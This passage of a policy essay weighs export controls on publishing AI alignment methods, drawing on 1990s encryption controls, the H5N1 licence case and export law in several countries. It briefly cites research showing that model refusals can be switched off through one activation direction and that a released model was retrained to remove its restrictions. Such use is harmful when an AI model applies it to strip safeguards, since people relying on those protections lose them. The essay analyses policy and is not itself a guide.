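Governments could also list the safety topics they are willing to share even with rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether cooperation on each of several topics would make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden weakness in a shared system.

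They judged verification and shared protocols less challenging than shared infrastructure and the evaluation of models. Verification includes ways to confirm how much computing power a developer has used, and shared protocols include common standards for reporting accidents. An encouraging precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

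The study helps less with the methods in the table. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate training methods, though they mention in passing that preference training can also improve a model's performance and still leaves models open to jailbreaks. Tests for hidden goals are closest to their category of evaluations, where the worry is that techniques for drawing out everything a model can do may also help a rival improve its own models.

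The four questions from Bucknall and colleagues do not cover censorship, and adding it would change some of the answers. They think rivals could evaluate monitoring systems together at less risk than they could evaluate the models themselves. These systems watch what a model does and can block dangerous outputs. But Ball and Hackemann warn that a more accurate filter also works better for censorship, and filters of this kind are probably why some Chinese chatbots withdraw an answer after they have begun to show it.

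## Would a restriction work, and what would it cost?

Even a well-drafted rule would achieve little if censors could get an equally good method elsewhere. The encryption controls are the best evidence here, because researchers counted the foreign alternatives in the 1990s and in 2015 measured some of the controls' lasting damage.

### How much the encryption controls held back

Opponents of the controls argued that foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. From 1993 the security company Trusted Information Systems catalogued encryption products worldwide, and critics often cited its totals. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated the foreign part of the catalogue in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They posted a call for information on specialist mailing lists and searched trade magazines, buyers' guides and the web. By May 1999 they had found 805 products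 from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. Of these, 139 came from Britain and 104 from Germany.

These totals are weak evidence of how many people used the products. The team confirmed ciphers with keys longer than 56 bits in at least 167 products, about one in five. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

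Hoffman and colleagues thought foreign products were as good as American ones on average. In 1996, a National Research Council committee had reviewed the earlier catalogue by Trusted Information Systems and formed a lower opinion of both. The company had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of them. Even the brochures revealed serious weaknesses, such as a British program that accepted a one-character key. The committee had no reason to think comparable American products were more secure.

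It nevertheless concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and the controls limited what they could sell abroad. Very few foreign companies built encryption into general software such as word processors. Most foreigners who wanted encryption had to find and install a separate program, and the inconvenience led them to use it less.

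The committee qualified this in two ways. Few Americans used encryption either, although they needed no licence to buy it, so indifference probably explained part of the low use abroad. And major powers designed their own codes, which American controls could not affect. The National Academies report concluded that, in the long run, export controls could slow the spread of products but "cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge".

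The government mostly wanted the delay. In July 1999 the NSA's deputy director told Congress that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted (McNamara 1999, *Statement for the Record*). She warned that lifting the controls at once would speed up adversaries' use of encryption and that the agency could lose much of the information it was gathering. Reviewing exports also showed the government what companies were selling, to whom and for what purpose.

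McNamara was defending her agency's powers, and outsiders could not check what it had intercepted. But the committee's findings support a modest version of her argument. For several years, the controls probably kept strong encryption out of software that people used without thinking about security. They did much less to stop a government or a determined individual from getting it.

### What the controls cost at home

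The committee could not produce a useful estimate of lost sales, partly because foreign customers who avoided American suppliers might never tell them why. Plausible figures for the affected market ran from several hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. Individual cases are clearer. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory group's account of Brokat, a German company that started by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. It grew from almost nothing to 250 employees in four years.

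The controls also weakened security inside the United States, where the law put no limit on encryption. Selling two versions cost more than selling one, so companies often sold the weaker version everywhere. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption, which American customers could replace but often would not. Netscape limited the encryption in its downloadable browser because foreigners could download it too, and many more Americans used that version than the stronger one sold in shops. One company removed all the cryptography from a product, even the part that checked users' identities, which the export rules treated leniently.

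Licensing also made it harder for companies to protect their foreign offices. One company that wanted to use its own encryption software to communicate with its foreign offices was still waiting for a licence after more than a year, although officials had told it that approval would be a formality. A multinational struggled to get strong encryption to a support office in China because a Chinese company owned the site. Intruders later broke into the office and apparently copied its computer files.

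Companies could also move the work abroad. RSA Data Security, which sold the RSA encryption system, announced a partnership to fund Chinese government scientists who would develop new encryption software. A company facing a restriction on alignment papers might hire researchers in a country where they could publish.

### The weak keys that outlived the rules

Some of the damage appeared long after the controls ended. In the 1990s, engineers built "export-grade" options with short keys into the protocols that protect web traffic, so that American software could comply with the rules. Many websites still accepted these options 15 years after the government stopped requiring them.

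In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker intercepts a connection and asks the website for a short, export-grade key. A fault makes the browser accept the key, although it never asked for one of that kind. The attacker can then break the key and read or alter the traffic. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put the cost of breaking a website's key at about $100.

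Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the web servers at all public internet addresses every day to see which accepted the weak keys. A week after the announcement, their list of exposed sites still included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

A related attack, Logjam, worked against the key-agreement method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that the method relies on a large prime number, and that export-grade versions used short ones. Of the exposed popular websites, 92% used one of two such primes. After a week of computation on each prime, the team could break a connection in about 70 seconds. Halderman, Heninger and colleagues found that mail servers were exposed too. In 2016 researchers announced a third attack, DROWN, which exploited a protocol from 1995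 that still offered export-grade encryption.

| Attack | Servers scanned | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | Secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust, 3 March 2015 | 36.7% |
| FREAK | The same group, 10 March 2015 | 6.5% |
| FREAK | The same group, 25 March 2016 | 1.8% |
| Logjam | Secure sites among the million most popular domains, March 2015 | 8.4% |
| Logjam | Mail servers using the SMTP protocol with encryption, 2015 | 14.8% |
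| DROWN | All secure web servers, 1 March 2016 | 33% |

The scans measured how many servers were open to attack, not how many had been attacked. Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers designed the protocol. That seems right, but browser bugs and website operators who left obsolete options switched on also contributed.

A restriction on alignment papers would not leave a weak setting in anyone's software, but a licence requirement for code or weights could weaken models in a similar way. A developer that wanted to release a model worldwide might leave out a controlled alignment method to avoid the licence, and everyone, including Americans, would then get the less reliable model.

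### Researchers and publishers who went beyond the law

Bernstein gave the courts sworn statements about how the encryption rules affected other people. The Ninth Circuit cited statements from Zimmermann, Junger and Demberger. Officials had found that Demberger violated the ITAR by posting an encryption program online. Bernstein's side chose these witnesses, so their statements show that the rules suppressed some work but not how much.

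Scientific publishers provide more recent evidence. In May 2019, the Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List. The IEEE, which had already been in a dispute with the Treasury over editing Iranian papers, then told its journals not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors, although those employees could still submit papers. It lifted the restriction in early June, after Commerce clarified what the rules required.

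A similar dispute arose in AI research in March 2026, when the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's most important meetings, announced that it could not accept papers from organisations under US sanctions. The policy affected several Chinese technology companies, and senior researchers resigned from conference roles in protest, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Computer Federation urged its members to stay away unless the organisers changed the rule. The China Association for Science and Technology stopped counting NeurIPS papers as qualifying work for its funding programmes, as The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported.

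The organisers apologised on 27 March, four days after releasing the handbook containing the policy, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that the handbook had linked to a Treasury search tool that covered more organisations than the conference needed to exclude. In April, after the ban had ended, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that Chinese scientists still feared further exclusions at short notice.

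The NeurIPS organisers only had to check where authors worked, and they still excluded too many people. Under a restriction on alignment methods, they would have to judge what each paper could help a reader do. Some organisers would probably reject borderline papers or ask authors for proof of a licence, even when the law required neither.

### What a censor can already read

No restriction could recall the methods that researchers have already published. These include most of the basic ways to steer a language model:

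- **Human ratings.** Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a scoring model on people's choices between pairs of examples, then trained another system to earn high scores. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this to large language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, using about 40 contractors.
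- **Written principles.** Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model criticise and compare answers using a list of principles, which replaced many of the human ratings.
- **Direct training on preferences.** Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a separate scoring model in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which made the process simpler and cheaper.
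- **Changes to internal activations.** Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models, including some from China. They could make the models refuse harmless requests or stop refusing harmful ones.

A censor can use any of these methods by choosing different raters, principles or examples. The papers don't guarantee a reliable result, but a competent laboratory can start from them without help.

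Chinese laboratories also publish methods of their own. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a scoring system rates each one. The method then works out how much better or worse than the group each answer was:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

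Suppose one of four answers scores 1 and the others score 0. The first gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Comparing answers within the group also removes the need for the second large model that older methods used to estimate how well an answer should do.

DeepSeek used GRPO for mathematics, but the formula works with any score, including one for following a party line. American developers have adopted GRPO too, including the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which has used it to train open models. If each country restricted its own papers, American researchers would lose useful methods as well.

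### How Chinese developers meet the content rules

Chinese developers already combine training with filters on the online service, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. The study found both "hard" censorship, where a model refuses to answer, and "soft" censorship, where it evades the question.

It also summarises earlier research which found that the political restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 model persisted across languages and carried over to other models trained on R1's answers. A filter on DeepSeek's website could not have passed the restrictions to other models, so at least some of the censorship seems to come from R1's training. DeepSeek could therefore already do part of what the invented alignment project's method does.

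The censorship in DeepSeek's R1 was not permanent. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained the model to answer political questions it had been avoiding, and released the new weights. Perplexity could do this because DeepSeek had published R1's weights. The retraining shows that steering methods can also remove censorship. A method that made such retraining much harder would be more valuable to a censor than another way to produce refusals.

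China's best models trail the best American ones by months rather than years. That gap measures general ability and is weak evidence of who is better at political control. Chinese developers may have more practical experience with political control because their government requires it.

### What a restriction could still withhold

A restriction could matter only for new methods, and only until a censor's developers found or obtained them some other way. Suppose *n* laboratories outside the rule's reach are working on the same problem. If each would need *T* years on average to find the method, and their chances of finding it are independent and constant over time, the first to succeed would take *T*/*n* years on average. If six laboratories would each need three years on average, the first would find the method in six months on average.

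The real wait could be longer if they all overlooked the same idea or if the first to find it kept it secret, and shorter if an engineer changed jobs or someone leaked a draft. The rule would also have to stop the first release, because researchers lose control of a paper once they publish it. Khawam (2026) makes this point about model weights in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

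The delays below are rough judgements for a strong Chinese laboratory, not measurements.

| What the rule would cover | Likely delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Methods published before the rule | None | Anyone can keep a copy |
| A new method that builds on public ones | A few months | Other laboratories are working from the same papers |
| A new method based on a surprising idea | Perhaps a year or more | Others may not know where to look |
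| Data, settings and engineering experience that a company never meant to publish | Possibly years | The company already keeps them secret, so a ban on papers adds little |

Restricting papers in the third row would do most to slow a censor, but officials would struggle to recognise these papers before anyone knew how well their methods worked. Even the NSA's experts missed the importance of the grant proposal that led to RSA. To catch the rare surprising idea, officials would probably have to review many ordinary papers too, delaying useful safety work each time.

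### Where the comparison with encryption fails

Encryption protects the people who use it, including from their own government, so its spread gave dissidents a tool they controlled. A better method for steering a model gives power to whoever trains it, and people in a censoring state may never be able to change the chatbot they use. The argument that publishing encryption would free ordinary people therefore applies much less well to alignment techniques, and someone who supported publishing encryption in the 1990s could consistently worry about publishing alignment techniques now.

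The difference in who benefits also makes a restriction less likely to work. The encryption controls were effective mainly against ordinary customers, but a restriction on steering methods would target a government whose capable AI companies can read the existing papers and pay people to improve on them.

Practical know-how could make a restriction more effective in AI than it was for encryption. A paper can contain a cipher's whole algorithm, although implementing it correctly is still hard. To reproduce a large model's behaviour, a laboratory may also need good examples, a reliable scoring system and many small decisions about training. DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of how it had trained the model, but not the full training data. An experienced engineer could pass on much that a paper leaves out, so the need for know-how is a stronger reason to take private technical help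 seriously than to restrict papers.

Publication also lets outsiders check whether a safety method works. A criminal could use what Arditi and colleagues found about switching off refusals, but so could developers who had thought their models were safe. A company could keep a method secret and publish only its test results, or let a government institute examine the method in confidence. From test results alone, other researchers would learn only how the model behaved on the questions the company chose. They would need to know how the method works to find questions on which the model would be expected to fail.

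## How other countries treat publication

A US restriction on alignment papers would apply to American technology abroad, because BIS claims jurisdiction over items of US origin wherever they are. A researcher in Rotterdam, London or Shanghai who developed the same method independently would be subject to local export law instead. The European Union, the United Kingdom and China do not control technology once it is public, but they protect unpublished work less clearly than the United States does. In 2012 the Dutch government required an export licence for a scientific paper that had not yet been published.

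### What EU law exempts

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation has a common control list for all member states. The list exempts technology "in the public domain", meaning technology made available without restrictions on passing it on. It also exempts "basic scientific research", defined as work done principally to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

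The American exclusion for fundamental research depends mainly on whether researchers intend to publish and are free to do so, while the European one depends on what the research is for. A German engineer doing applied work on a listed technology may therefore need a licence to send a draft to a colleague in Boston, even if the engineer intends to publish it. European law is also stricter about code, because its exemption for basic research covers technology but not software. Source code for a listed program generally stays controlled until it is public or on general sale.

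European researchers have more freedom in one respect, because the EU has no general equivalent of the deemed export. A professor in Delft can usually explain a listed technology to a Chinese doctoral student in the same building without a licence. The main exceptions concern help with weapons of mass destruction and some military uses.

No entry on the EU list seems to describe alignment methods. If European officials wanted to restrict these methods because they could be used for censorship abroad, they would have a better legal basis than American officials, because the EU regulation names human rights as a ground for control. Article 5 allows controls on unlisted tools for covert surveillance that may be used for internal repression, so it probably doesn't cover training methods. Article 9 is broader and lets a single member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security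 or human rights. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to control advanced chip-making machines.

Authors could challenge such a control under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects scientific research and academic freedom, or under the European Convention on Human Rights. Neither gives them as strong a presumption against prior restraint as the First Amendment does. In a 1991 case about newspaper extracts from a former British spy's memoirs, the European Court of Human Rights said that the Convention does not forbid prior restraints outright but that they need "the most careful scrutiny". A government has to show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

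### A licence for a flu paper

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, wanted to know whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. His team introduced a few mutations, then passed the virus from ferret to ferret ten times. The resulting virus could travel through the air to ferrets in neighbouring cages.

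Fouchier sent a paper to the American journal *Science* in 2011. That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journal leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. It gave the same advice to *Nature* about a related paper by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The board's advice was not binding. In March 2012 it reviewed revised versions of both papers and supported publishing them, although it was divided over Fouchier's.

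The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*. The EU list covered highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the technology for developing or producing them, and officials thought the paper's methods section contained such technology. Fouchier first said he would submit it without a licence, which could have meant up to six years in prison, but then applied under protest. The government granted the licence on 27 April, and *Science* published the paper in June. Kawaoka's paper had come out in May, and he had not needed an American export licence.

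Erasmus already had its licence but objected to the requirement because it wanted to establish that scientists need no permission to publish. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled against Erasmus, holding that judges should read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation exists to stop the spread of dangerous weapons.

Fouchier could not rely on the exemption for basic research because, in the court's view, his team had the practical goal of making the virus transmissible through the air. The method was not already in the public domain either. Other scientists had published many of the individual techniques, but Fouchier's team had chosen among them, combined them and added its own steps.

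In its reasoning on basic research, the court arguably mistook the means of the experiment for its aim. The team made the virus transmissible to find out what makes a virus transmissible, and most laboratory science involves making something happen on purpose. But Fouchier had also defended the work by saying it would help health officials watch for dangerous mutations and test vaccines. Those benefits were a good reason to do the research, and they also made it harder to describe as having no practical aim.

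In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set the ruling aside. It reasoned that Erasmus had nothing left to gain from its objection because the government had granted the licence, so the lower court should not have decided the case on its merits. The appeal court did not say whether the paper was basic research or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. The Haarlem ruling therefore has no legal force, though no higher court has rejected its reasoning. A cautious European university may still ask for a licence in a similar case.

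The invented alignment paper would probably fail the Haarlem court's test because it has a very practical aim, which is to make a model stop helping with nerve agents. A study of how models represent dangerous subjects internally would have a better claim to be basic research, even if a censor could learn just as much from it. The test matters only if the method is on a control list, as H5N1 was.

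### Britain and Australia

British law uses the same two exemptions, because the UK kept an earlier version of the EU regulation after leaving the Union. Section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 separately protects academic communication. Ministers may not make an order that regulates communication "in the ordinary course of scientific research", or the act of making information generally available to the public, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than it must. Academics, including the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, campaigned for this protection while Parliament was considering the bill.

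Section 8 does not distinguish basic from applied research, so it could protect drafts of the alignment paper that fall outside the European exemption. But the minister who makes an order also judges whether it is necessary, although a court could review that judgement. The section also limits only orders made under the 2002 act, whereas much of the British list comes from the EU regulation. Someone whose draft covers technology on that part of the list may have to rely on the narrower exemption for basic research.

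Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act requires authors to get approval before publishing listed military technology. They can publish listed dual-use technology without approval, unless the defence minister sends them a notice forbidding it on the ground that it would harm the country's security, defence or international relations. This spares most authors the delay of a licensing system, but the minister can stop a dangerous paper only if he or she learns about it before it appears.

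### China's draft catalogue

China has proposed controls on AI technology that treat publication much as the AI Diffusion Rule did. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the July 2025 edition, the catalogue is one of three main documents that list what China controls. The other two list dual-use items.

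China's draft would add 40 technologies to its export controls, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) says the controls would not cover AI technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes.

The magazine writer 荣 (2026) lists many of the technical thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. The table gives the main ones for models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters.

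| Technology | Draft treatment | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Models that provide services after training on China's "core data" | Banned | None given |
| Core technology of large models | Licence | Any one of: at least 10²⁶ training operations; at least 2 trillion parameters; among the world's ten most capable models |
| Agent planning | Licence | Splits a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy, and completes 90% of them |
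| Agent tool use | Licence | Handles at least 200 outside tools and picks the right one 90% of the time |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Banned | Meets the performance thresholds for restricted agents |
| Computing clusters | Licence | 10,000 accelerator chips |

The training threshold is the same number of operations the United States used in the Diffusion Rule. The ranking threshold will be harder to apply, because a model could drop out of the top ten, and perhaps no longer be subject to export controls, when foreign companies release better ones.

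None of the items that 荣 describes is a method for aligning a model or controlling what it says. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a Xinhua report (谢 and 黄, 2026), gives other AI examples from the ministry that concern hacking: a ban on technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and a licence requirement for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. Two parts of the draft could still matter to alignment researchers. One is the information processing category, where a content filter would most naturally belong and which the magazine article does not discuss. The other is the "core technology" of a large model, which could include unpublished methods for training it to follow instructions or refuse requests.

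The exclusion covers technology that is already public, so it leaves open what an author must do before publishing something on the list. The business news site Caixin (财新网) reports in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) that, according to the ministry, models already released as open source are outside the draft and future releases can get an automatic licence. Officials say that in most cases this licence will let the exporter proceed as soon as it applies. They promise the same for joint research that uses foreign resources. They have not said whether a new paper describing a listed technology needs a licence.

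An automatic licence is a small burden, but the developer still has to tell the government before releasing a model, and officials could later make approval less automatic. American law requires no application for a comparable release.

**Access to a model.** China's ministry takes a narrower view of exports than the US Commerce Department did in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. A company needs a licence for a restricted Chinese model only if it installs the model abroad, so foreigners may use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface without one. Installing it on the company's own foreign cloud qualifies for an automatic licence.

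One duty is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before exporting any technology in the draft, and this includes exports they had started but not finished. Registration applies when:

- they transfer ownership of the technology abroad;
- they license it for use abroad;
- its owner or controller becomes a foreign entity;
- the ministry tells them to register.

They must report who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. The ministry's spokesperson said the duty would help officials learn about demand for such exports and guard against risks, according to the state broadcaster 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Public comments closed on 15 November. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

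These triggers are designed for business deals. 荣 connects the policy to Manus, a Chinese agent company that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026. Posting a paper does not transfer ownership or control. Posting code under an open-source licence is less clear, because the licence lets people abroad use it. If the code implements a listed technology, its author would be wise to register.

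Chinese authorities can also stop a paper without using export law. In April 2020, two Chinese universities posted notices on their websites that papers on the origin of the coronavirus needed approval from central government officials before submission. A Chinese author with a sensitive alignment result may worry more about such an instruction than about the export catalogue.

### Posting the alignment paper from abroad

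Suppose the invented project's two authors recruit a third, who works in Rotterdam, London or Shanghai and puts the paper, the code and the weights online from there. The modified model is small and was already public. The middle column of the table gives the likely position today, and the last column gives the likely position if the third author's government had put methods for steering a model on its control list.

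| Third author's location | Today | If the method were listed there |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | May post everything | Would need a licence for the paper on the Dutch government's 2012 view, unless the work is basic research; would probably need one for code and weights in any case |
| London | May post everything | The same exemptions apply; if ministers listed it by an order under the 2002 act, they would also have to show that restricting research communication was necessary |
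| Shanghai | May probably post everything, since the known entries do not cover the method | Code and weights could get an automatic licence; the position of the paper is unclear |

The Rotterdam author would face the same question about uploading as an American with unpublished product research, because making the method available to readers outside the EU is itself an export. But the EAR allow Americans to send drafts to reviewers and co-authors abroad. The EU regulation has no such provision, and the Dutch government applied the regulation's licence requirement to a journal submission.

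Suppose that only the United States restricts the method and its rule covers published papers. The American company's researcher would break the rule by emailing a draft to any of the three cities without a license. If the third author then posted the draft, BIS could treat the posting as a further export of American technology, though it would have trouble enforcing the rule against someone who never travels to the United States or works with American firms.

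The United States could ask its allies to adopt the same restriction. The usual forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose control on intrusion software took four years to fix. Its members, which include Russia but not China, decide by consensus. The European exemptions for public-domain technology and basic research also appear in the Arrangement's lists, so the members would have to agree to change them before a shared entry could cover a published paper.
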